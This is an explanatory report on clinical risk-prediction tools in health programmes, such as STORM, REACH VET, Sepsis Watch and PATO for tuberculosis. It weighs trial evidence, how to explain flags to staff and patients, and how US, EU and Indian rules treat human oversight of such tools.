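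The administration also tested whether pressure helped. In its order, it told a random half of the centres that those completing fewer than 97% of their reviews within six months would get outside coaching and closer oversight. AHRQ reports that the level of oversight did not affect how centres went about the work. The target was for completing reviews, so staff could meet it whatever they decided about a patient, unlike Tamil Nadu's target for confirming severe illness.

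### When a review may do harm

The wider order may have harmed some patients. During the trial, 28,251 people received a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder, meaning harmful or addictive opioid use. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher if their medical centre was already reviewing the top 5% (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). Among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds were nearly six times as high as in the control group (5.87, 1.85 to 18.58).

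One worrying explanation is that doctors under the wider order became quicker to stop prescriptions, and that some patients then suffered withdrawal or turned to more dangerous drugs. The evidence for this is indirect. The order may have changed which patients doctors diagnosed, so those diagnosed before and after it may not have been equally ill. The researchers also decided only after the trial to look at prescriptions. Patients who died within days of a diagnosis could not receive another prescription, which affects both groups but makes the sixfold figure hard to interpret.

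Another possibility is that staff were short of time. AHRQ notes that medical centres struggled with the extra reviews when the order widened. If specialists spent their time reviewing a longer list of patients, people newly diagnosed with addiction may have waited longer for help.

These results are compatible with the fall in deaths among the patients whom STORM selected, because reviews may help most people on a list while harming those whose treatment ends as a result. Leaving the decision to staff does not prevent this harm, because a doctor who has to review a patient on opioids for an overdose-prevention programme may feel expected to stop the drug. The same harm is less likely in a tuberculosis programme, since hardly anyone would end a patient's treatment because the patient might abandon it. But an unwelcome home visit can still do harm, so the programme should record what its reviews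 lead to as well as how many take place.

The same score could also correspond to different levels of risk in different racial and ethnic groups. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* examined 84,473 patients with STORM scores just below the top 5%. Black patients were less likely than white patients with similar scores to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely to die, partly because the groups differed in age.

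A single threshold would therefore select some Black patients at lower actual risk than white patients who scored just below it. This is the opposite of the bias in the American algorithm based on healthcare spending. A score that is too high gives patients a little extra care if the review brings a naloxone kit and a conversation, but it causes pain if it leads a doctor to cut a painkiller that the patient needs. Incomplete records could also explain some of the gap in recorded events, but this is less likely for deaths.

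### Outreach to veterans at high risk of suicide

The Veterans Health Administration had already introduced another programme, REACH VET, in 2017. Each month, a model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who re-evaluate each patient's treatment and contact the patient. The clinician and patient then decide together what to add, such as a written safety plan, more frequent contact or help with coping.

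Staff did more of this work over time. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021), McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues report that clinicians re-evaluated the care of 46% of the selected patients in March 2017 and 88% by December 2018. The share they tried to contact rose from 43% to 86%. They reached a little over 70% of the patients they tried to contact.

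The administration introduced REACH VET everywhere without randomising, so McCarthy and colleagues compared patients whose risk scores were in the top 0.1% with patients just below that threshold, and with similar patients from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. A before-and-after comparison alone could have overstated the programme's effect, because a recent suicide attempt raises a patient's score. Many people therefore enter the top 0.1% at their worst moment and would improve somewhat without any help. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before selection to the six months after.

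| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before REACH VET | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Attempts fell by seven percentage points in the top group even when nobody was using the scores. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore give the programme an effect of ten points, while the comparison in the table gives two. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues put the reduction at five points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Oddly, this simple adjustment more than doubles the effect, so two points may be the safer figure. Patients in the programme also kept slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

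*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years and found that the programme had no detectable effect on deaths. With the programme, the suicide rate over that time could have been anywhere from 32% lower to 24% higher. Suicide is rare even among high-risk veterans, and the team estimates that detecting a 10% difference within a year would require about 1.4 million patients. The team also points out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods than those who survive an attempt, so a programme could prevent attempts without preventing many deaths.

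The results for deaths from all causes are more precise. In the first six months, the rate was between 7% lower and 15% higher with the programme. If REACH VET had reduced deaths by about as much as the STORM reviews seem to have, Dent and colleagues would probably have seen it. The two programmes served different patients, and doctors can do more about a dangerous prescription than about many other causes of death. Still, the comparison is reason to treat STORM's 22% with caution until someone repeats the trial.

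### Calls to mothers in India

None of these studies can show how much the predictions themselves contributed, because a model chose the patients who got extra attention. The same attention might have helped patients chosen another way just as much.

A trial by the Indian charity ARMMAN measured the effect of personal calls from staff separately from the effect of using a model to choose who gets them. ARMMAN sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which covered 23,003 women over seven weeks. In one group, a model chose which women staff would call each week, based on whom a call seemed most likely to help. In a second group, staff called women in a fixed order. In a third, ARMMAN started no such calls.

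Listening fell about 30% less in the group where the model chose whom to call than in the other groups. Calls in a fixed order achieved little, so choosing the right women mattered more than making calls. Callers decided how to handle each conversation but not whom to phone. The trial lasted only seven weeks and measured whether women listened to the messages, not whether they or their babies were healthier.

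### HIV clinics in Africa

The closest trial to the work of a treatment programme took place at 24 HIV clinics in western Kenya. Kohler, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data‐informed Stepped Care (DiSC) to improve adolescent and young adult HIV care*, enrolled 1,911 patients aged 10 to 24 in 2022 and followed them for a year. At 12 clinics chosen at random, staff used a ten-question checklist at every visit to place each patient on one of four steps:

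- quick medicine pick-ups and longer gaps between visits for patients who had been on treatment for a year, had no recent serious infection and had the virus under control
- standard care for patients who did not qualify for this or preferred not to have it, and for those who were pregnant or breastfeeding
- counselling for patients who had signs of depression or had recently missed visits
- intensive support, such as home visits and help with transport, for patients whose virus was not under control.

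The checklist uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. It left staff less choice than STORM or REACH VET did, because the answers determined the step. Patients could still ask for standard care.

| | Checklist clinics | Other clinics | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits missed by more than 30 days | 8.5% | 8.3% | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.20) |
| Patients lost to follow-up, per 100 per year | 7.7 | 8.0 | 1.00 (0.71 to 1.41) |
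| Tests showing the virus not under control | 7.7% | 9.7% | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.16) |

The checklist did not keep more young people in care. Patients in both groups attended more than 90% of their visits on time or within 30 days, so there was little room for improvement. The clinics without the checklist also offered most of the same services, though not the systematic mental health counselling.

The checklist saved time. Almost two-thirds of patients started on the lightest step, and clinics that used the checklist had about 5% fewer visits. Kohler and colleagues conclude that staff gave more patients lighter care without causing more missed visits. However, the trial does not rule out some harm, since its interval for loss to follow-up includes an increase of up to 41%. Patients also qualified for lighter care through a year of treatment and a good test result, so the trial is not evidence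 that a programme can safely reduce visits because a model predicts that a patient will stay in care.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to predict which young patients would drop out. In *Development and validation of a prediction tool to support engagement* (2023), Wilson, Agot and colleagues reported C-statistics of 0.66 with survey answers and 0.61 with clinic records alone. They concluded that such tools would be of limited use in routine care.

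No trial of a machine-learning model for keeping people in HIV treatment appears to have reported patient outcomes yet. The studies from 2025 still mostly measure how well the models predict. In *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care*, Maskew, Parrott and colleagues (2025) applied a South African model to the records of two earlier trials that had tested something else. In *Use of machine learning in predicting continuity of HIV treatment*, Ijaiya, Troncoso and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure how well models performed in Nigeria. None of the nine studies that Kwarah and colleagues reviewed had calculated whether the benefit of correct flags would outweigh the harm of wrong ones, although this is much easier than running a trial.

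An earlier Nigerian project put a model into clinics, but it flagged no patients during the field test. Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria*, trained the model on 136,747 patients to predict who would fail to return for a second month's medicine. They then added it to the records system and selected ten sites for the test. Between April and July 2022, the model scored only 25 new patients, because clinics had begun giving most newcomers three months' medicine at once. The highest score was 25.7%, below the 50% risk threshold for a flag, so nobody received the extra support that the project had planned.

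In the project's records, the share of patients who interrupted treatment fell from 58.6% among those who started before 2017 to 14.2% among those who started between October 2019 and February 2021. This fall came before the model's field test, in which it flagged no patients. Yet *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, a review published in 2026, states that interruptions fell from 58.6% to 14.2% after the model became part of the national records system. Someone who read only the review would think the model had prevented three-quarters of interruptions.

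The fall in treatment interruptions may also explain why the model flagged nobody. If the 25 new patients were like those of 2019 to 2021, three or four would have interrupted treatment. A 50% threshold was far too high for a programme in which one in seven patients dropped out, though it may have seemed reasonable when more than half did.

### Is a duty to review better than a score alone?

The most direct evidence comes from STORM, where a duty to review made staff about seven times as likely to review a patient whose score they could already see. In the Vanderbilt trial of suicide alerts, pop-ups also led to far more documented assessments than quiet notices did. Staff can easily ignore a score on a screen, so a programme that wants them to think about particular patients should probably require it.

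We can't tell whether patients then do better by comparing PRISMATIC, in Wales, with STORM, in the veterans' hospitals. The difference in results can't be put down simply to STORM's compulsory review, because the Welsh practices also had to review patients to earn their payments. Staff in both trials were free to decide what to do. The trials also differed in many other ways. STORM's reviewers had expertise in pain and mental health and a list of specific remedies, such as naloxone, while Welsh doctors worked mostly alone or in ordinary practice meetings, with little extra help to offer. The Welsh team counted admissions, which a good review can increase, while the clearest benefit in STORM was fewer deaths.

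Giving staff a risk score can also be enough, without requiring them to consider it. Colorado's child-protection teams were free to ignore their scores, and children still seem to have benefited. But those teams already met to discuss every report, so they did not need to be told to pay attention to the scores. Health visitors have no such meeting, and many of PATO's flags led to no recorded intervention, so health visitors may need a duty to consider the score.

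The duty should be small enough for staff to carry out properly. When the veterans' hospitals extended reviews from the top 1% to the top 5%, they had up to five times as many patients to consider, and most of the added patients were still not reviewed within four months. The Welsh practices met their duty and then stopped. A phone call within a week to each patient PATO flags would be small enough, and is more likely to help if the health visitor can then arrange transport, treat side effects or bring in a counsellor.

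India's tuberculosis programme could test whether this works by randomly assigning clinics to three groups. The first would carry on as usual, the second would receive the list of flagged patients, and the third would receive the list and be required to phone everyone on it. The model would score patients at all the clinics so researchers could compare similar patients across the groups.

About 9% of flagged patients are lost to follow-up. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 7%, the trial would need about 3,000 flagged patients in each group. It would probably need two or three times that many, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. It should also follow unflagged patients, since most of the extra cost in Wales came from people nobody had to review. Wadhwani AI's published totals include nearly 35,000 flagged patients, enough for a trial of this size.

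## What should staff and patients be told, and what does the law require?

A health visitor who opens PATO's list needs to know what the flags predict, how far to trust them and what her supervisor expects her to do. She can't learn any of this from the name "decision support". The name also makes little legal difference, because the legal question is usually whether staff can really reach their own view.

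### What staff need to know

A usable statement of a tool's role covers six points:

- The outcome and the period. "May stop treatment for a month or more" is much clearer than "high risk", which a health worker could take to mean that the patient is likely to die or to infect others.
- How often the tool is wrong, in both directions. Staff need figures both for flagged patients who stay in treatment and for patients who stop without a flag.
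- The patients on whom nobody has tested it, such as people in another state.
- What a flag asks staff to do. They can follow "phone within a week", but "prioritise" could mean almost anything.
- What nobody may use the score for, such as cutting visits or refusing food.
- Who answers for the decision, and who answers for the tool.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the people closest to an automated system tend to take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. A health visitor could be blamed for dismissing a flag or for neglecting someone the tool didn't flag. To protect staff, the programme should settle beforehand that she is responsible for considering the flag and recording what she did. The officials who chose the tool, the threshold and the number of staff are responsible for those choices.

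The best-known format for such a statement is Model Facts, a one-page label from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, much like the leaflet in a packet of medicine. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed it and, in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, applied it to Sepsis Watch, a Duke model that estimates an adult emergency patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next few hours. The label gives the model's inputs, where its training data came from and how well it performed, followed by directions and warnings.

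The warnings are the most useful part. Staff should not use the model in intensive care, or at another hospital, without testing it there first. A high score is not a diagnosis, and the model gives no reasons for it, so clinicians have to weigh it against everything else they know about the patient. The hospital should also stop using the model if clinical staff raise concerns about its usefulness, though few programmes give staff opinion that much weight in writing.

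Sendak and colleagues described how they designed the label but did not report whether it changed anyone's decisions. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because explanations of a biased model barely helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A peer educator would also learn little from a C-statistic. A label like this is probably most useful to the people who choose and supervise a tool, and health workers need something shorter.

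### How Duke's nurses passed on the scores

Staff learn a tool's role mostly from what happens when it flags someone. Duke introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in late 2018. Two accounts describe how it worked in practice: "The Human Body Is a Black Box" (2020), by Sendak, Elish and other members of the project, and *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins.

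Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores on a tablet; the emergency doctors did not get alerts on their own screens. When a patient's risk was high, a nurse reviewed the patient's record and then phoned the doctor in charge. The doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis, and if so, the nurse tracked whether treatment happened on time.

This arrangement made it clear to everyone that the score was a reason for the nurse and doctor to talk about a patient. The doctor could disagree simply by saying so, and the nurse could pass on information the score left out.

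The phone calls were harder than the workflow diagram suggested. The nurses worked in another part of the hospital and usually had not seen the patient, and they were calling busy, higher-ranking doctors about those doctors' own patients. Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses learned when to call and how to word the call so that it did not sound like an order. The nurses also read the record closely so that they could explain why the patient was at risk if a doctor asked, because they could not get the reason from the model. Elish and Watkins argue that the tool depended on this work, most of which the hospital had not planned for.

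Staff can also easily mistake a prediction for a diagnosis. A doctor who hears "high risk of sepsis" may examine the patient, find no sepsis and conclude that the tool was wrong, although the score was for the next few hours. Staff could make the same mistake with PATO's flags, which cover a much longer period. If a health visitor finds a flagged man taking his medicine every day in week two, that does not show the flag was wrong.

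The Duke accounts come largely from people who worked on the project or studied it closely at one wealthy hospital, and they don't show that phone calls work better than alerts. Most tuberculosis clinics have no spare team of nurses to make such calls. But a programme could use the basic idea by having health visitors and a supervisor spend ten minutes a week discussing flagged patients, provided the supervisor asks "what did you find?" rather than "why haven't you visited?"

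### A sample notice

Here is how a district might explain a tool like PATO to its health workers, using the published figures until it has its own:

> Every Monday, your app marks some of your tuberculosis patients for extra support. A computer program chooses them by comparing their records with those of earlier patients to estimate who may stop treatment for a month or more. The program is often wrong. About 91 of every 100 patients it marks will not stop treatment, and it misses about 4 in 10 of the patients who stop. We have not yet checked how well it works in this district. Please phone each marked patient within a week, or choose a reason for not phoning. You decide whether to visit and what help to offer. Unmarked patients may also need you, so if you are worried about one, add them to the list and they will get the same help. Never use the list to cut or delay anyone's usual care,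 or to refuse food or a hospital bed. Do not show it to patients' relatives or neighbours. You are responsible for looking at the list and recording what you did. The district TB officer is responsible for the list and for giving you time to use it. Nobody will punish you for disagreeing with it. If it seems wrong, or leaves you too little time for other patients, phone the district office.

Supervisors should get the same notice, because they can't be expected to keep its promise not to punish disagreement if they haven't read it. Before sending the notice out, the district could test it by having ten health workers read it and asking them how many of ten marked patients will stop treatment. If most of them answer "seven or eight", the notice isn't clear enough.

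### What to tell patients

Unlike staff, patients can be harmed by being told about a flag. Tuberculosis programmes used to call people who stopped treatment "defaulters". In *Language in tuberculosis services* (2012), Zachariah and colleagues argued that such words blame patients, and the World Health Organization has since adopted "lost to follow-up". A health worker who tells a woman that a computer predicts she will abandon treatment makes the same accusation before she has done anything.

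Golub (2018), in *PrEP Stigma*, argued that offering HIV prevention drugs mainly to people labelled "high risk" attaches a stigma to taking them. Similarly, if neighbours learn that food kits or extra visits go to "high-risk" patients, they may guess who drinks or who is infectious.

The label would also be misleading, since "you are likely to stop" is false for nearly everyone who would hear it. Staff could instead say "people in your situation sometimes find it hard to keep going", which is accurate and opens a conversation about what might get in the way.

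Not telling patients about these tools also carries risks. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), by Platt, Nong and colleagues, reports a survey of about 2,000 US adults in which roughly 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified if AI was used in their care. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nong and Platt, found that about two-thirds of respondents had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. A patient who discovers by accident that the clinic has been scoring her risk will probably trust it less, and a tuberculosis programme needs her trust throughout six months of treatment.

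The closest evidence about individual flags comes from suicide prevention, where Yarborough and Stumbo (2021) asked patients of American health systems about models that identify suicide risk from medical records. Most accepted the idea, but they worried about privacy and the consequences of a wrong flag. None of these studies involved people with tuberculosis in India, who may care more about who sees the list of flagged patients than about whether a computer produced it.

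A sensible compromise is to tell all patients about the tool but say little about individual flags unless someone asks. When treatment starts, the clinic could explain that it uses a computer program to help decide whom to phone more often, that the program never reduces anyone's care, and that patients can ask about it. When the health visitor phones a flagged patient, she can say, "We call some patients more often in the first few months. Is this a good time?" If the patient asks why he was chosen, she should answer truthfully and mention how often the program is wrong.

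The patient should also be able to refuse the extra calls or ask the clinic to leave him off the list without losing his usual care. The programme could ask 20 or 30 patients what they think of the explanation before using it across a district, at little cost.

### The American test: can the clinician check the basis?

In the United States, software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

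Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or make recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

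To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends plain-language information about the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the developers built and tested the model, and whether the patients in its data resemble the clinic's own. The software should also show what is missing or unusual in a particular patient's record. These recommendations are close to what Model Facts provides, but importantly add information about the individual patient.

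The FDA bases part of its reasoning on automation bias, which it expects to be worse when staff must act urgently and have no time to consider anything else. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion however well the developer explains it. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency previously dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and it still hasn't defined "time-critical". Its examples give some idea of where the line falls:

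| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
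| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and oxygen levels | Device |
| Detects sepsis or stroke from the patient's information and alerts staff | Device |

On this reading, a tool like Sepsis Watch is a device, even though a nurse and a doctor discuss every patient before anyone acts. A display like Tamil Nadu's, which is meant to get severely ill patients into hospital immediately, is probably a device too.

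PATO's prediction covers months, which puts it closer to the first row of the table. But its most important input was whether anyone had entered the patient's bank details, and the FDA expects accepted sources to support an input's relevance to care. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because clinicians can't see which variables most influenced its suggestions. A PATO flag shown without an explanation has the same problem. A health visitor's freedom to ignore the flag would probably not be enough for an exemption, though this is an inference, because the FDA gives no example of a model that predicts who will abandon treatment.

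The exemption also depends on who uses the tool. It does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. It might also not cover software that gives scores to uncertified peer educators or lay counsellors, because the FDA defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care.

A programme can still use software that counts as a device, but the manufacturer then has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which may include getting clearance before selling it. Software stays within the exemption only if staff can understand the basis for its output and have enough time to review it, so having a clinician sign each decision is not enough.

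### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, so a programme first has to find out whether its tool is one. The list in Annex III of the Act includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential services, "including healthcare services", or to grant, reduce or revoke those services (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

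The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that closely match the distinction between adding care and redistributing it. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the category, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. The Commission does include a system that helps a local authority share out limited hours of home care among eligible people. It also includes several systems that leave the final decision to a case handler, because their output materially influences what the case handler does.

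PATO's list looks more like the home-care example because it influences who gets scarce visits first. A programme that guaranteed everyone's usual care would have a better case for falling outside the Act's high-risk category, but it would still use flags to prioritise patients for the extra help. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile individuals, and scoring each patient's likely behaviour seems to be profiling.

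None of this is final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and were due for further consultation before adoption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A tool can also be high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess before sale, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that emergency triage systems may qualify as medical devices, so a tool like Tamil Nadu's could be high-risk on this basis.

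For high-risk systems, the rule on human oversight is Article 14, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override its output
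- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the organisation using the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and report the problem. Employers must tell workers before introducing such a system at work. Public authorities must check that the system is in the EU's register and can't use it if it isn't. When an Annex III system helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must also inform those people, so a programme in the EU could not keep a tool like PATO secret from its patients.

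A signature would not meet these duties if the signer lacked the training or authority to disagree. The European Commission's text mentions support but not time, which a health visitor with 40 files runs short of first. Neither article explains how to show that the people overseeing a system catch its mistakes.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product laws. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A public programme that buys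 a tool in 2027 could therefore have three years before Article 14 applies to the tool.

Providers of any kind of AI, and organisations using it, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The duty had been to ensure that staff understood it well enough, but the European Parliament and Council weakened this in July 2026, partly because of the burden on small firms. A notice like the one above, with an hour's training, would be a reasonable start.

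### When a score is itself the decision

EU data-protection law already applies, and it addresses more directly whether a score supports a decision or determines it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

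The judges worried that the law would have a gap if only the lender's final step counted as a decision. The lender might be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to, so the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. In a second case, about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, the court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a company actually used their data to reach such a result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

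The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to a European health programme. Suppose a developer sends scores to clinics, and the clinics stop home visits for 98% of low-scoring patients. Even if a nurse approves every change, the developer's score could still count as the decision. The programme would then need a legal basis such as explicit consent or a specific law, with stricter conditions because the data concern health. Patients could also put their case, contest the result and ask for a person to reconsider it. A score that only prompts an extra phone call is less likely to count, because the call has little effect on the patient.

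The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A programme would have much better evidence that a person made the decision if it recorded staff's own view before they saw the score, and their reasons afterwards, than if it stored only a signature. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so European programmes should check the current text before relying on the details.

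### Discrimination rules and India's guidelines

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in their use of "patient care decision support tools". The definition is broad enough to include a paper checklist.

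Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule doesn't forbid such inputs. An American clinic that used a points table like McNairy and colleagues', which adds a point for being male and counts age, would have to know this and consider whether the table disadvantages anyone. The ban on discrimination also covers tools without these inputs, such as the algorithm that scored Black patients too low because it predicted spending.

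This rule covers tools that support clinicians' decisions, so it still applies when a person signs off on the tool's recommendations. If a nurse approves 100 unfair recommendations, the provider has still discriminated. A programme should therefore compare recall and precision between groups, as PATO's developers did when they found that it missed a larger share of the women who dropped out than of the men. The comparison is of little use unless the programme acts on the gap, for instance by asking health visitors to pay closer attention to the women on their lists.

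PATO operates in India, where none of these foreign rules apply. The main health-specific standard there is the Indian Council of Medical Research's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023), which is ethical guidance rather than a statute. Its first principle is autonomy, which includes keeping a "human in the loop" to oversee the system. Under the guidelines, patients should know when AI plays a part in their care and be free to refuse it. Other principles cover safety, accountability, privacy, fairness and validation (testing whether the tool works for the people it will serve).

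A programme that follows the Council's guidelines would have to tell patients about PATO, let them opt out, make clear who is accountable and test the tool on local patients. It is less clear whether staff sign-off is enough, because "human in the loop" can describe a health visitor who forms her own view or one who routinely approves the tool's output without doing so. But even with sign-off, a programme would not meet the guidelines if the tool had not been validated locally or if nobody was accountable for it.

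### Does a duty of human oversight work?

Most of these rules depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that this is their central weakness. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They often can't tell good advice from bad, and they make mistakes both in following the software and in overriding it.

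Green's second criticism is more serious for governments. A human oversight policy that can't work may still make a tool acceptable, because officials can answer doubts about the tool's accuracy by pointing to the person who checks it. They can also blame that person when something goes wrong. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

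The AI Act treats automation bias largely as something staff should be aware of, but people can know about a bias and still have it, as the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan may have shown. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it deals poorly with two other causes, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but only the programme can reduce a health visitor's caseload or stop her supervisor from following up every flag.

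One reply is that Green's evidence doesn't apply to every kind of oversight. Allegheny County's hotline workers often compensated for scores that were too low, and Colorado's teams chose better with a score than without one. These workers had information that the model lacked, as health visitors often do. In many of the experiments where people appeared to be poor overseers, they had little information beyond what the computer had.

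Others accept much of the criticism and ask what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions. The person overseeing the system needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, enough control over their own attention and actions, and the right intentions. A health visitor who can dismiss a flag meets the first condition. She fails the second if nobody has told her what the flag means, and she may well fail the third at the end of a ten-hour shift. A programme can check and partly fix these problems, so the conditions are more useful to it than a general duty to keep a human involved.

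Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions either. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the oversight they propose. The public should then be able to review their case and approve or reject it. This process could delay useful tools, and patients could be lost to follow-up during the delay. That objection is strong for a list that prompts extra phone calls, because its errors do little damage, but weak for a tool that could reduce someone's care.

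The evidence Green asks for would not be hard to collect for PATO. The programme could run a test on past patients' records that includes some deliberately wrong flags, and count how many of those flags health visitors catch with 20 seconds per name and how many with two minutes. If they caught almost none, the programme would learn, before any patient depended on human oversight, that the oversight it promised did not work.
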